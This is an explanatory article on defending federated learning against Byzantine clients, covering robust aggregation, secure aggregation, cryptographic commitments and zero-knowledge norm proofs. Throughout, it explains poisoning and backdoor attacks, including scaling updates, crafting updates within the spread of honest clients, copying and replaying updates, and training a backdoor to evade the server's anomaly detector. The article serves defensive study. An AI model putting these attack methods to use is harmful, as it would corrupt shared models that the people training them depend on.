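# Cryptographic commitments and cross-round consistency checks against Byzantine updates in federated learning

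## What is a Byzantine update, and why is it hard to detect?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their many owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people actually type, but few people would want to upload that. So each phone trains the model on its own text and sends back only the resulting change to the model. Hospitals or banks that are not allowed to pool their records can collaborate in the same way. Researchers call the participants clients and the coordinating party the server.

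Because clients keep their data private, the server has no data against which to check the long list of numbers each client sends, so a dishonest client can send numbers that damage the shared model. Two kinds of defence address this problem. Cryptographic commitments bind a client to the numbers it sends and let it prove properties of them. Cross-round checks compare what a client sends now with what it and others sent earlier.

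### One round of training

A model is a vector $w$ of $d$ numbers, its parameters, and $d$ commonly runs into the millions. At the start of round $t$ the server picks $m$ clients and sends them the current global model $w^t$. Client $i$ copies the model and goes through its own data in small batches $b$. After each batch it shifts its copy a short way:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w_i; b)$$

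Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are on the batch. Its gradient $\nabla \ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the client steps the opposite way, and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. When the client has finished, it subtracts the model it received from the model it now has and sends the difference, its update:

$$\Delta_i = w_i - w^t$$

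The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

Then the next round begins, usually with a different selection of clients. McMahan and colleagues also weight each client by the size of its dataset, which the plain average here omits for brevity. In a simpler variant, each client sends a single gradient computed on its local data, and the server takes the gradient step. The word "update" covers what clients send in either version.

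### Byzantine clients and what they want

A Byzantine client may send anything, alone or in coordination with others. The term comes from distributed computing, where Leslie Lamport and his colleagues used it in 1982 for machines that fail in arbitrary ways. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) apply it to learning in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, where Byzantine machines may ignore the protocol, know the whole system and the learning algorithm, and collude. The definition covers both a phone with a faulty memory chip and a phone under an attacker's control. This breadth is useful because a defence whose guarantee holds for arbitrary vectors doesn't need a list of known attacks.

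Untargeted poisoning lowers the global model's overall accuracy, and the operator will eventually see that training has stalled. A backdoor leaves overall accuracy intact and makes the model err only on inputs the attacker chose, so an operator who measures only overall accuracy will not notice it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the example of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird but otherwise works normally.

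Attackers also differ in where they intervene. In data poisoning, a client falsifies its training data, for instance by labelling pictures of a 7 as a 1, and then follows the training procedure correctly. In model poisoning, it alters the procedure or writes the update it wants. Direct control over the update makes an attacker much more effective. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor with model poisoning, compared with 400 with data poisoning.

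### One client against nine

That leverage comes from the average. Take ten clients and look at a single coordinate of their updates. Nine honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The tenth wants to push the parameter down and has arrived at −2.9. If it sends that number, the average is (9.0 − 2.9)/10 = 0.61, and the model still moves in the honest direction, only more slowly. So the client multiplies its update by ten before sending it:

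$$\frac{9.0 - 29}{10} = -2.0$$

The global model now moves twice as far as the honest clients would have moved it, and in the opposite direction.

Changing the weights does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server combines the updates by any weighted sum with non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, a single Byzantine client can force the result to be any vector $U$ it likes. It sends

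$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\Delta_i$$

With ten equal weights, this is ten times $U$ minus the sum of the honest updates, and $U = -2$ gives the −29 in the example. The formula assumes that the attacker knows the other updates. Late in training, the attacker hardly needs to know them, because honest clients change the model very little. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) waited until the model was accurate and then planted a backdoor with one client in one round. The client scaled its update by a factor of 30 in a digit-recognition task with 30 clients per round, and by a factor of 100 in an image task with 40 clients per round.

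The median of the same ten numbers, including −29, is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the tenth client had sent −29,000, because the median depends on the order of the values and an extreme value takes up only one place in that order.

Robust aggregation, the older approach that commitments and cross-round checks supplement, builds on this property. The coordinate-wise median takes the median separately in each of the $d$ coordinates. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Dropping one value from each end of the ten numbers above gives 0.975. Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole vectors. Given $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest score. In the example,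 $f = 1$, so each score uses seven neighbours. The −29 scores about 6,280, and the selected update, one of the 1.0s, scores 0.08. Krum must count only near neighbours because, if it summed distances to all updates, some colluding clients could send remote vectors to pull the centre of the whole set towards them, and another could then send that centre and have it selected. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

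All of these rules require an honest majority. If half the clients collude, they can form a cluster as large and as tight as the honest one, and the vectors alone are not enough to tell the two apart. Krum's guarantee requires slightly more, $2f + 2 < n$, so it covers at most three Byzantine clients in ten. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) states that any rule requires $n > 2f$, and that even then its worst-case squared error, measured from the honest average, is at least $f/(n-2f)$ times the variance of the honest updates. That factor is 1/8 for one Byzantine client in ten and 2 for four in ten.

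A malicious majority is less of a concern in the largest deployments. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the installations of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. At attacker shares they consider realistic, even plain averaging held up fairly well against untargeted attacks. With 0.01% of clients sending crafted updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from 83.4% to 73.4% on a handwriting task. These results do not extend to backdoors, for which one client in one round can be enough.

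### Honest clients disagree

The bound of Bareilles and colleagues scales with the variance of the honest updates, which is large in federated learning. Updates lie close together when every client's data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning sampled at random from one common source. But a phone holds one person's vocabulary, and a hospital's scans reflect the patients of its region. With such non-IID data, honest clients' updates point in different directions. Experimenters usually simulate this by splitting the classes of a public dataset among clients according to a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the split more uneven, and when $\alpha$ is well below 1, a client may see only some of the classes.

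Suppose the nine honest clients in the example send −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Their average and median are still 1.0. The tenth client now sends −2.9 without any scaling, and the median of all ten drops to 0.5. The trimmed mean is also 0.5, after discarding both the −2.9 and the honest 5. A filter that excludes the client farthest from the median would exclude the honest 5, which is 4.5 away, and keep the −2.9, which is 3.4 away. Such false positives fall on clients with unusual data, whose contribution the others cannot replace.

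This affects Krum most because it keeps one update and discards the rest. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 1,000 clients, the plain average and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy and the median 84.2%, while Krum reached 46.9%. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that Krum can fail by switching between subgroups of honest clients or by selecting a malicious update that lies in the middle. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of collaborating hospitals, cites theoretical results showing that the share of Byzantine clients robust rules can tolerate drops well below one half on non-IID data.

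An attacker can use the spread deliberately. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes several ways to do this. The attack "A Little Is Enough" estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values in each coordinate and sends $\mu - z\sigma$ for a modest $z$. The nine scattered values above have $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, so $z = 1.5$ yields −2, a number that one of the honest clients also sent. Inner product manipulation sends the honest average multiplied by a small negative factor. With a factor of −0.5, the update points in the opposite direction to the honest average but is half as long, so a norm bound (an upper limit on an update's length) will not catch it. In the mimic attack, Byzantine clients copy one honest client's update. Every vector the server receives is then one that an honest client computed,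 but the repetition gives the copied client's data too much influence.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a term to the attacker's training loss that penalises whatever the server's anomaly detector measures, such as the angle between the submitted model and the global one. The attacker's client then trains a model to contain the backdoor and also pass the detector.

### The server may not see the updates at all

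In the examples so far, the server could read the ten numbers. Many systems prevent this because an update can reveal the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a word-prediction model that has a parameter for each word in its vocabulary. The gradient for that parameter is non-zero only if the user typed the word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user recently typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation is a protocol that lets it learn the sum without learning any individual update.

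The protocol works with masks that cancel. Clients first turn their updates into whole numbers by scaling and rounding, and do all arithmetic modulo some large number $R$, so that results wrap around as on a clock. Each pair of clients $u < v$ agrees on a random vector $s_{u,v}$. Client $u$ adds it to its own update and client $v$ subtracts it, so that client $u$, holding update $x_u$, sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

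Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the sum of the $y_u$ equals the sum of the $x_u$ modulo $R$. Suppose $R = 100$ and clients A, B and C hold 12, 7 and 30. A and B agree on the mask 61, A and C on 25, and B and C on 88. A sends 12 + 61 + 25 = 98. B sends 7 − 61 + 88 = 34. C sends 30 − 25 − 88 = −83, which is 17 modulo 100. The server adds 98, 34 and 17 to get 149, which is 49 modulo 100 and equals 12 + 7 + 30. To the server, each of the three numbers it receives is uniformly random when considered alone.

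In practice, each pair of clients derives its long mask from a short shared key, so the clients do not have to send one another vectors with millions of entries. If a client loses its connection, its masks remain uncancelled in the sum. Clients therefore give one another shares of their keys beforehand, and the remaining clients, if there are enough of them, can reconstruct the missing masks. But if the client's message was only late, the server could then remove its pairwise masks and read its update. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask of its own, and the others help the server remove only one of the two kinds of mask for any client. In the original protocol, every client pairs with every other. *DisAgg* (2026) summarises a successor, SecAgg+, in which each client exchanges masks with only a few neighbours, so the server's communication grows as $N \log N$ in the number of clients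 instead of $N^2$.

Masks hide a manipulated update as thoroughly as an honest one. The server cannot sort masked values to find a median or compute the distances between them that Krum needs, and if the sum looks wrong, it cannot trace the fault to a client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore count secure aggregation as an advantage for the attacker. In principle, the clients and the server could use general-purpose secure computation to evaluate a robust rule jointly on encrypted updates, but Lycklama and colleagues judge the overhead prohibitive. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), who designed the protocol, acknowledge in the full version of *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that nothing checks the inputs. A server may recognise an absurd sum and repeat the round with other clients, but a client that doubles its real values is hard to detect.

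They also suggested a possible remedy, in which each client gives a zero-knowledge proof that its numbers lie in the permitted range, revealing nothing else about them. At the time, even one such proof would have required more resources than the entire protocol. The general approach is for the client to fix its update with a commitment, a short value that conceals the update and prevents the client from changing it later, and then prove statements about the update, such as that it respects a norm bound. This suits updates that the server cannot read, but it does little against the −2 in the earlier example, which lies within any range wide enough for the honest clients.

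A client with unusual data is better compared with its own past updates than with those of other clients, whose data differ. Its updates should be unusual in a similar way from one round to the next. *ProDiGy* (2025) observes that several robust aggregation methods already use the history of clients' gradients in this way. However, to follow one client through several rounds, the server needs some view of that client's individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

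## What does a commitment stop a client from doing?

To commit to a value $x$, a client picks a fresh random number $r$, computes a short value $c = \mathrm{Commit}(x, r)$ and publishes $c$. To open the commitment later, the client reveals $x$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute $\mathrm{Commit}(x, r)$ and check that it equals $c$.

The scheme is hiding if $c$ reveals nothing about $x$. In the usual test, an observer picks two values, receives a commitment to one of them and cannot tell which, except by guessing. The scheme is binding if the client cannot open $c$ to a different value. Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023), in *ByzSecAgg*, state this for whole update vectors. Any attacker with realistic computing time who looks for two vectors $\nu$ and $\nu'$ must satisfy

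$$\Pr\big[\nu \neq \nu' \ \text{and}\ \mathrm{Commit}(\nu) = \mathrm{Commit}(\nu')\big] \le \epsilon(\kappa)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the security parameter, which grows with the size of the keys, and $\epsilon$ shrinks faster than $1/\kappa^c$ for every positive $c$. Pairs of different vectors with the same commitment must exist, because the commitment is much shorter than the vector, but binding means that nobody can feasibly find such a pair.

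### Hashes and Merkle trees

The simplest commitment uses a cryptographic hash function $H$, such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The client draws a random string $s$, the salt, and publishes

$$c = H(s \,\|\, x)$$

where $\|$ means writing one string after the other. To open $c$ as something else, the client would need a collision, two inputs with the same hash. A function is collision-resistant if finding one is infeasible, and for a 256-bit hash a generic search takes about $2^{128}$ attempts.

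The salt keeps the committed update hidden. Without it, an observer could hash every candidate and look for a match, which is trivial for a single parameter rounded to 8 bits because it has only 256 possible values. An update with a million parameters has too many possible values to list, but an observer could still confirm a correct guess. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues require only that nobody can work out the committed vector. This requirement is weaker than hiding, and an unsalted commitment could also meet it if the vector is hard to guess. Collision resistance alone does not guarantee hiding, so proofs usually treat the hash function as if it were random.

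With a plain hash, the client must reveal the entire update to prove a single entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the client cuts its update into eight blocks and hashes each with its own salt, which gives eight leaves, $L_1$ to $L_8$. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, $H(L_1 \| L_2)$, $H(L_3 \| L_4)$ and so on, hashes the four results in pairs, and hashes the last two together. The final hash, the root, is the commitment. To open block 3, the client sends the block, its salt and three hashes: $L_4$, the hash above $L_1$ and $L_2$, and the hash above $L_5$ to $L_8$. The server recomputes the hashes from block 3 upwards and compares the result with the root. To substitute a different block 3, the client would need a collision somewhere on that path.

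Each doubling of the number of blocks adds one hash to an opening. With about a million blocks, an opening contains the block, its salt, and 20 hashes totaling 640 bytes. A client can commit to its training data in the same way, with one leaf per example, and later show the server a few examples without uploading the rest.

Hashes work poorly with secure aggregation, where the server learns only the sum of the updates. The hash of a sum has no usable relation to the hashes of its terms, so the server cannot check the sum against a list of hashes.

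### Pedersen commitments

Pedersen commitments do allow this check. They use a group, a set of elements that can be multiplied with one another, in which the powers of an element $g$ run through $q$ different values and then repeat, where $q$ is a large prime. Computing $g^a$ from $a$ is easy. Recovering $a$, the discrete logarithm of $g^a$, is believed to be infeasible in a well-chosen group. As Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, define it, the commitment to a number $x$ uses a random $r$ and a second, independent element $h$:

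$$C(x, r) = g^x h^r$$

The client works with whole numbers, as in secure aggregation. Exponents wrap around at $q$, so it can write −2 as $q - 2$. Multiplying two commitments adds their contents:

$$g^{x_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{x_2}h^{r_2} = g^{x_1 + x_2}\,h^{r_1 + r_2}$$

Suppose the three clients from the secure aggregation example, who hold 12, 7 and 30, choose the random numbers 4, 9 and 2. The product of their commitments is $g^{49}h^{15}$. Secure aggregation gives the server the sum 49 and, if the clients also run it on their random numbers, the sum 15. The server computes $g^{49}h^{15}$ from these sums and checks that it matches the product of the commitments. If client C had committed to 30 but put 37 into the masked sum, the server would obtain 56 instead of 49, and the check would fail. The server would then know that someone cheated, but not that it was client C.

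All of this depends on nobody knowing the discrete logarithm of $h$. A toy group shows why. Calculate modulo 23 with $g = 2$, whose powers repeat after eleven steps, so $q = 11$. Let $h = 8$, which is visibly $g^3$. A client commits to 5 with $r = 10$:

$$g^5 h^{10} = g^{5 + 3\cdot 10} = g^{35}$$

It can also open this commitment as 8 with $r = 9$, because

$$g^8 h^9 = g^{8 + 3\cdot 9} = g^{35}$$

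Both expressions equal 4 modulo 23. In general, a client that knows the exponent $a$ in $h = g^a$ can open a commitment to any $x'$ by choosing $r' = r + (x - x')/a$ modulo $q$. Conversely, two different openings of one commitment reveal the exponent, since $a = (x - x')/(r' - r)$. In the example this is $(5 - 8)/(9 - 10) = 3$. Breaking the binding property is therefore exactly as hard as finding the discrete logarithm of $h$. The participants can derive $h$ by hashing a public phrase to a group element, so that nobody chooses the exponent or knows it from the start.

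The same calculation proves that the commitment is hiding. For every possible $x'$, exactly one $r'$ gives the same commitment, so the commitment is equally compatible with all values, and even unlimited computing power would not help an observer find the committed one. Hiding therefore does not depend on the assumption that binding needs.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), an overview, explains that RoFL, the system of Lycklama and colleagues, adds $g^r$ to each commitment so that the server can check the sum of the random numbers. Publishing $g^r$ fixes $r$. In the toy group, a client that publishes $2^{10} = 12$ can no longer claim $r = 9$, which would require $2^9 = 6$. Binding is now unconditional, but hiding is not. Anyone who knows that $a = 3$ can compute $12^3 = 3$, which is $h^{10}$, and divide the commitment 4 by it to get $9 = 2^5$, which reveals the committed value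 5. A server that had secretly chosen $h$ as a known power of $g$ could read every client's update in this way.

### If someone finds the logarithm

Since all clients use the same $h$ in every round, finding its logarithm once would break all their commitments. A large quantum computer could do this with Shor's algorithm. Hash commitments are much less vulnerable, because known quantum algorithms only speed up the search for collisions, and a longer hash offsets the speedup.

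The damage a quantum computer could do by computing discrete logarithms depends on whether binding or hiding relies on those logarithms being hard to compute. A plain Pedersen commitment relies on this for binding, which matters mainly while the round is running. A quantum computer built in fifteen years could not change a model trained today, but it would let a client open an old commitment to a different value and so deny what it had sent. If the commitment is published together with $g^r$, hiding relies on the logarithm, and an eavesdropper who stores the commitments now could read the updates once such a computer exists.

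A threat that needs no quantum computer may already exist. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and said that the public faced no immediate threat. Pedersen commitments could be affected if the weaknesses concern elliptic curves, since implementers usually compute the commitments on these curves, often with 256-bit keys. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thinks these curves are likely broken or much weaker than believed. He infers this because the US National Security Agency has advised operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports hearing from an unnamed source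 that the common 256-bit curve P-256 "was broken", which to cryptographers can mean only that it is weaker than expected. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because the agency had already specified P-384 in earlier guidance and might have issued the same list without any new attack. The public evidence is inconclusive. A system that uses 256-bit curves for its commitments could move to P-384, which Valsorda thinks might do as a stopgap.

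A lasting replacement is harder to find. The post-quantum standards that the US government recommends cover key exchange and signatures, and neither provides commitments that a server can add. Researchers have built additive commitments from lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main standards. However, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on some problems over structured lattices, which are more efficient to use than unstructured ones. Against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices.

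### Committing before anyone reveals

Even without any further proof, a commitment stops a client from adapting its update after seeing the others', provided that everyone commits before anyone reveals. To enforce this order, the server sets a deadline for commitments, publishes the complete list, and only then asks for the updates.

Having to commit first makes little difference to the attack on the average. In the ten-client example, the attacker used the honest sum of 9.0 to choose its update of −29, which made the average −2.0. If it has to commit first and guesses a sum of 6.0, it sends −26 and the average becomes −1.7. Colluding clients can also train honestly on their own data to estimate what the others will send.

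After the deadline, a client can still refuse to open its commitment. If it sees the other updates first, it can decide whether to include its own in the round. The server can exclude a client that does not open, but it cannot easily distinguish a refusal from a lost connection.

Committing first also hinders the copying that the mimic attack relies on, but only with an extra precaution. Even if client B cannot read client A's update, B can submit A's commitment as its own, wait for A to open it, and repeat the opening. With Pedersen commitments, B can also disguise the copy by multiplying A's commitment by $g$ and later opening the result as A's value plus one. For a hash commitment, the input should include the client's identity $i$ and the round number $t$, giving $H(t \,\|\, i \,\|\, s \,\|\, x)$, so that A's opening fails under B's name.

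For a Pedersen commitment, the client can prove when it commits that it already knows the opening. RoFL includes a proof of knowledge of this kind. In its standard form, the client picks random numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$ and computes $T = g^{k_1}h^{k_2}$. It hashes $C$, $T$, its identity and the round number to obtain a number $e$, and then sends $T$ together with

$$u = k_1 + e\,x, \qquad v = k_2 + e\,r$$

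The server recomputes $e$ and checks that $g^u h^v = T \cdot C^e$. The random values $k_1$ and $k_2$ hide $x$ and $r$. Client B cannot reuse client A's proof because B's identity changes $e$, and B cannot make a new proof without knowing $x$ and $r$. An attacker who controls ten clients can still commit to the same vector ten times, and the commitments will look unrelated if each uses a fresh $r$.

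Some protocols have clients send parts of their updates to one another or to several servers, and a Byzantine client might send inconsistent parts to different recipients. If all recipients hold the same commitment, each can check its part against that commitment. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues therefore assume an authenticated broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone and identifies the sender. Over separate private connections, a client could send each recipient a different commitment, and the recipients would have to compare the commitments they received.

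A client that digitally signs its commitment cannot later deny having sent it. This is useful when a backdoor is discovered many rounds after it was planted. The server can then demand that the clients from a suspect round open their commitments, and the signatures prove which client sent each one.

### Old messages in new rounds

Without a round number, an attacker could carry out a replay attack by recording an honest client's signed commitment and proof in round 12 and submitting them again in round 40, when the same update might undo some of the model's progress. To prevent this, the client signs the commitment together with the name of the training task, the round number, its own identity and a hash of the global model it received. The server checks every field against the current round and rejects the old message because it still contains the number 12. The attacker can't change the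 number to 40 without invalidating the signature.

A client can still reuse its own vector from round 12 by committing to it again with a new random number and signing it for round 40. The new commitment differs from the old one and all its fields are correct, so the server can detect the repetition only by comparing the values inside the two commitments.

### A poisoned update commits just as well

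The commitment $g^x h^r$ does not depend on how the client arrived at $x$. The client that wants to send −2 commits to $q - 2$, proves that it knows the opening, signs with the correct round number and opens the commitment on request. It passes every check described so far, as would a client that sends −29.

Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues build this limit into their design by distinguishing two types of Byzantine behaviour. A client may choose a malicious update, or it may send messages that are inconsistent with the protocol. They use commitments only against inconsistent messages and leave malicious updates to the aggregation rule. Other systems, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, also test the committed value itself, for example with a zero-knowledge proof that it respects a norm bound. If the commitment were not binding, a client could prove the bound for a harmless vector and add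 a different one to the sum.

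## How can a server limit an update it cannot read?

A server that holds only a commitment to an update can enforce a limit if the client proves that the committed value respects it. Opening the commitment would give up the privacy that secure aggregation provides, so the client needs a zero-knowledge proof. *No Vandalism* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the properties such a proof must have. It is complete if an honest client can always convince the server of a true statement. It is sound if a cheating client has only a negligible chance of convincing the server of a false one. It is zero-knowledge if the server learns only that the statement is true.

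### Convincing without showing

The proof of knowledge from the previous section is a small example. In its interactive form, the server picks the challenge $e$ at random after it has received $T$. Take the toy commitment $C = 4$, which contains 5 with $r = 10$. If the client picks $k_1 = 3$ and $k_2 = 1$, it sends $T = 18$. If the server then picks $e = 2$, the client answers with $u = 3 + 2\cdot 5 = 13 \equiv 2 \pmod{11}$ and $v = 1 + 2\cdot 10 = 21 \equiv 10 \pmod{11}$. Both sides of the server's check, $g^u h^v = T \cdot C^e$, equal 12.

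A client that could answer two different challenges, $e$ and $e'$, for the same $T$ could calculate $x = (u - u')/(e - e')$, and $r$ in the same way, so it would know an opening. A client that knows no opening can therefore prepare for at most one challenge, and in a group of realistic size the server will almost certainly pick another.

The server learns nothing about $x$ because it could have produced the exchange itself. It could choose $e$, $u$ and $v$ at random and calculate $T = g^u h^v C^{-e}$, and the result would pass the check and look exactly like a real exchange. A real exchange is convincing only because the client had to send $T$ before it saw $e$. When the client computes $e$ as a hash of $T$ and the other public values, it still has to fix $T$ first, and the server no longer needs to reply.

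### From knowing a number to bounding it

A range proof shows that a committed number lies between two limits. The simplest method uses binary digits. Suppose the server accepts whole numbers from −4 to 3 and the client has committed to −2. The server multiplies the commitment by $g^4$, which adds 4 to the committed number, so the permitted range becomes 0 to 7. Three binary digits can express exactly these numbers, and the client's value is now 2, or 010. The client commits to each digit separately and proves that every digit satisfies $b^2 = b$, which only 0 and 1 do, and that $4b_2 + 2b_1 + b_0$ equals the shifted value. A client that committed to −29 would fail because its shifted value would be −25, which the group stores as $q - 25$, a number too large for three binary digits.

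A separate proof for every digit of every parameter would be very long. Bulletproofs, a proof system from 2018, combines the conditions on all digits into one equation between two long vectors. The client then folds the vectors to half their length again and again, and sends two group elements per fold. For $d$ parameters of $b$ bits each, the proof contains

$$2(\log_2 b + \log_2 d) + 4$$

group elements, which is 46 for 262,144 parameters of 8 bits. Its soundness depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. An attacker who could compute them could prove false bounds, even about a commitment that is unconditionally binding.

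### One commitment per parameter

RoFL applies this method to whole updates. The client first converts each parameter into a whole number of 8 or 16 bits, rounding up or down at random so that the errors average out. For each resulting number $x_j$ it then sends the pair

$$\big(g^{x_j}h^{r_j},\; g^{r_j}\big)$$

The first half of the pair is a Pedersen commitment. The client takes $r_j$ from the cancelling masks of secure aggregation, so the commitment is also the masked value that the server adds up. Lycklama and colleagues thus ensure that the value a client proves something about is the value that enters the sum, because the client never sends a second copy that it could falsify. A short additional proof shows that both halves contain the same $r_j$.

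For the three clients that hold 12, 7 and 30, the first halves multiply to $g^{49}h^{15}$, as before, and the second halves to $g^{15}$. The unmasking step of secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the random numbers, which it checks against $g^{15}$. If a client's inconsistent key shares made this step return 16, the check would fail and the server would abandon the round. If the check passes, the server divides the first product by $h^{15}$ to get $g^{49}$. It then recovers 49 by finding a discrete logarithm, which is easy here because a sum of small whole numbers has few possible values.

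The range proofs limit each entry, and therefore the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest entry in absolute value. This only loosely limits the update's Euclidean length, which is $B\sqrt{d}$ if all $d$ entries reach the limit $B$. In RoFL's digit-recognition model, which has 44,426 parameters, a limit of 0.01 per entry permits a length of 2.1.

Limiting the length itself, the $L_2$ norm, allows a few parameters to change a lot as long as the rest change little. It requires a proof about the sum of squares. For each parameter the client sends another commitment, $c'_j = g^{x_j^2}h^{r'_j}$, and must show that it contains the square of the number in $c_j = g^{x_j}h^{r_j}$. The two are related by

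$$c'_j = c_j^{\,x_j}\, h^{\,r'_j - x_j r_j}$$

so the client proves that it knows an exponent that turns $c_j$ into $c'_j$, up to a power of $h$, and that this exponent is the number inside $c_j$. The server multiplies all the $c'_j$ to obtain a commitment to the sum of squares, and the client adds one range proof that this sum is below $B^2$.

Without the limits on individual entries, an oversized update could pass that proof, because exponents wrap around at $q$. In the toy group, where $q = 11$, an entry of 5 passes a limit of $B^2 = 4$ because its square, 25, wraps around to 3. RoFL therefore also requires every entry to be smaller than $B$. This doesn't restrict honest clients any further, since an update with a larger entry would break the length limit anyway.

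### Testing only some of the entries

Range proofs use more resources than any other part of the system, so RoFL can check only a random sample of entries when it enforces an $L_\infty$ bound. The server chooses the sample after the clients have committed to their updates, and because the commitments are binding, clients cannot then correct the sampled entries. If a fraction $p$ of the entries breaks the limit, a sample of $s$ entries misses all of them with probability about $(1-p)^s$. For $p = 0.5\%$, sampling roughly 3,700 entries reduces this probability to one in a hundred million, regardless of the model's size.

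How well sampling protects the model then depends on how few entries an attacker needs. In RoFL's single-round attack on the digit task, 81.8% of the malicious entries exceeded the limit. Lycklama and colleagues also tried an attacker that scales up only its largest entries and clips the rest. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this always worked with 10% of the entries, worked less than half the time with 5%, and failed with 2%. On digits, the attacker still needed more than 2%. The assumed 0.5% leaves some margin against these attacks, but no guarantee. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) rejects sampling as a defence for federated learning because an attacker can corrupt a model by making large changes to one or a few entries. Sampling also fails for the $L_2$ norm, because a single unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around.

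ACORN proves an exact $L_\infty$ bound for the complete vector instead of a sample. A single 256-bit commitment covers a vector of any length. The client first proves limits on random combinations of the entries, which rules out values so large that the arithmetic would wrap around. It can then prove the exact bound by writing a number as a sum of squares, which shows that the number is not negative. Clients still use the ordinary masks of secure aggregation and jointly prove that the masks cancel.

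### Measuring length along random directions

RiseFL, the system of Zhu and colleagues, tests the length of an update $u$ without a range proof for each parameter. Let $a$ be a vector whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product $\langle a, u\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\|u\|^2$, the squared length of $u$. The average of several squared inner products therefore estimates the squared length, and more vectors give a better estimate. For example, take the update $(3, 4)$, whose length is 5, and the random vectors $(0.5, -1.2)$, $(1.1, 0.4)$ and $(-0.7, -0.9)$. The inner products are −3.3, 4.9 and −5.7, and their squares average 22.5, compared with a true value of 25.

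The protocol for one round works as follows. Client $i$ commits to each parameter $u_l$ as $y_l = g^{u_l}w_l^{r}$, with one random number $r$ for the whole update and a separate public base $w_l$ for each parameter. Once all clients have committed, the server publishes a random value, and everyone derives the same $k$ random vectors from it. For each vector $a$, anyone can calculate

$$\prod_l y_l^{\,a_l} = g^{\langle a, u\rangle}\Big(\prod_l w_l^{\,a_l}\Big)^{r}$$

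which is a commitment to the inner product. The client then proves that each of the $k$ inner products is small enough to square without wrapping around, commits to the squares, and proves that their sum does not exceed a threshold. With $k = 1{,}000$ it needs about a thousand range proofs, even if the model has a million parameters.

The order of these steps matters because a client that knew the vectors in advance could choose a huge update perpendicular to all of them, which is easy in a space with a million dimensions. Every inner product would be zero, and the update would pass. The server must not choose the vectors freely, because if it sent $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ every time, the proofs would reveal the approximate size of the client's first parameter. The protocol therefore generates the vectors by hashing the server's random value together with all clients' public keys.

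The sum of the squared inner products, divided by $\|u\|^2$, follows a chi-square distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. For $k = 1{,}000$ its mean is 1,000 and its standard deviation about 45. An update whose length is exactly $B$ thus produces a sum near $1{,}000\,B^2$, but Zhu and colleagues place the threshold $\gamma B^2$ much higher, at about $1{,}700\,B^2$. They choose $\gamma$ so that an honest client fails with a probability of at most $2^{-128}$. The price is some slack for dishonest clients. Apart from small rounding terms, an update of length $cB$ passes with probability

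$$F(c) = \Pr\left[\chi^2_k < \frac{\gamma}{c^2}\right]$$

For $k = 1{,}000$ this gives approximately the following values.

| Length of the update | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| $1.2B$ | over 99.9% |
| $1.3B$ | a little over half |
| $1.4B$ | 0.1% |
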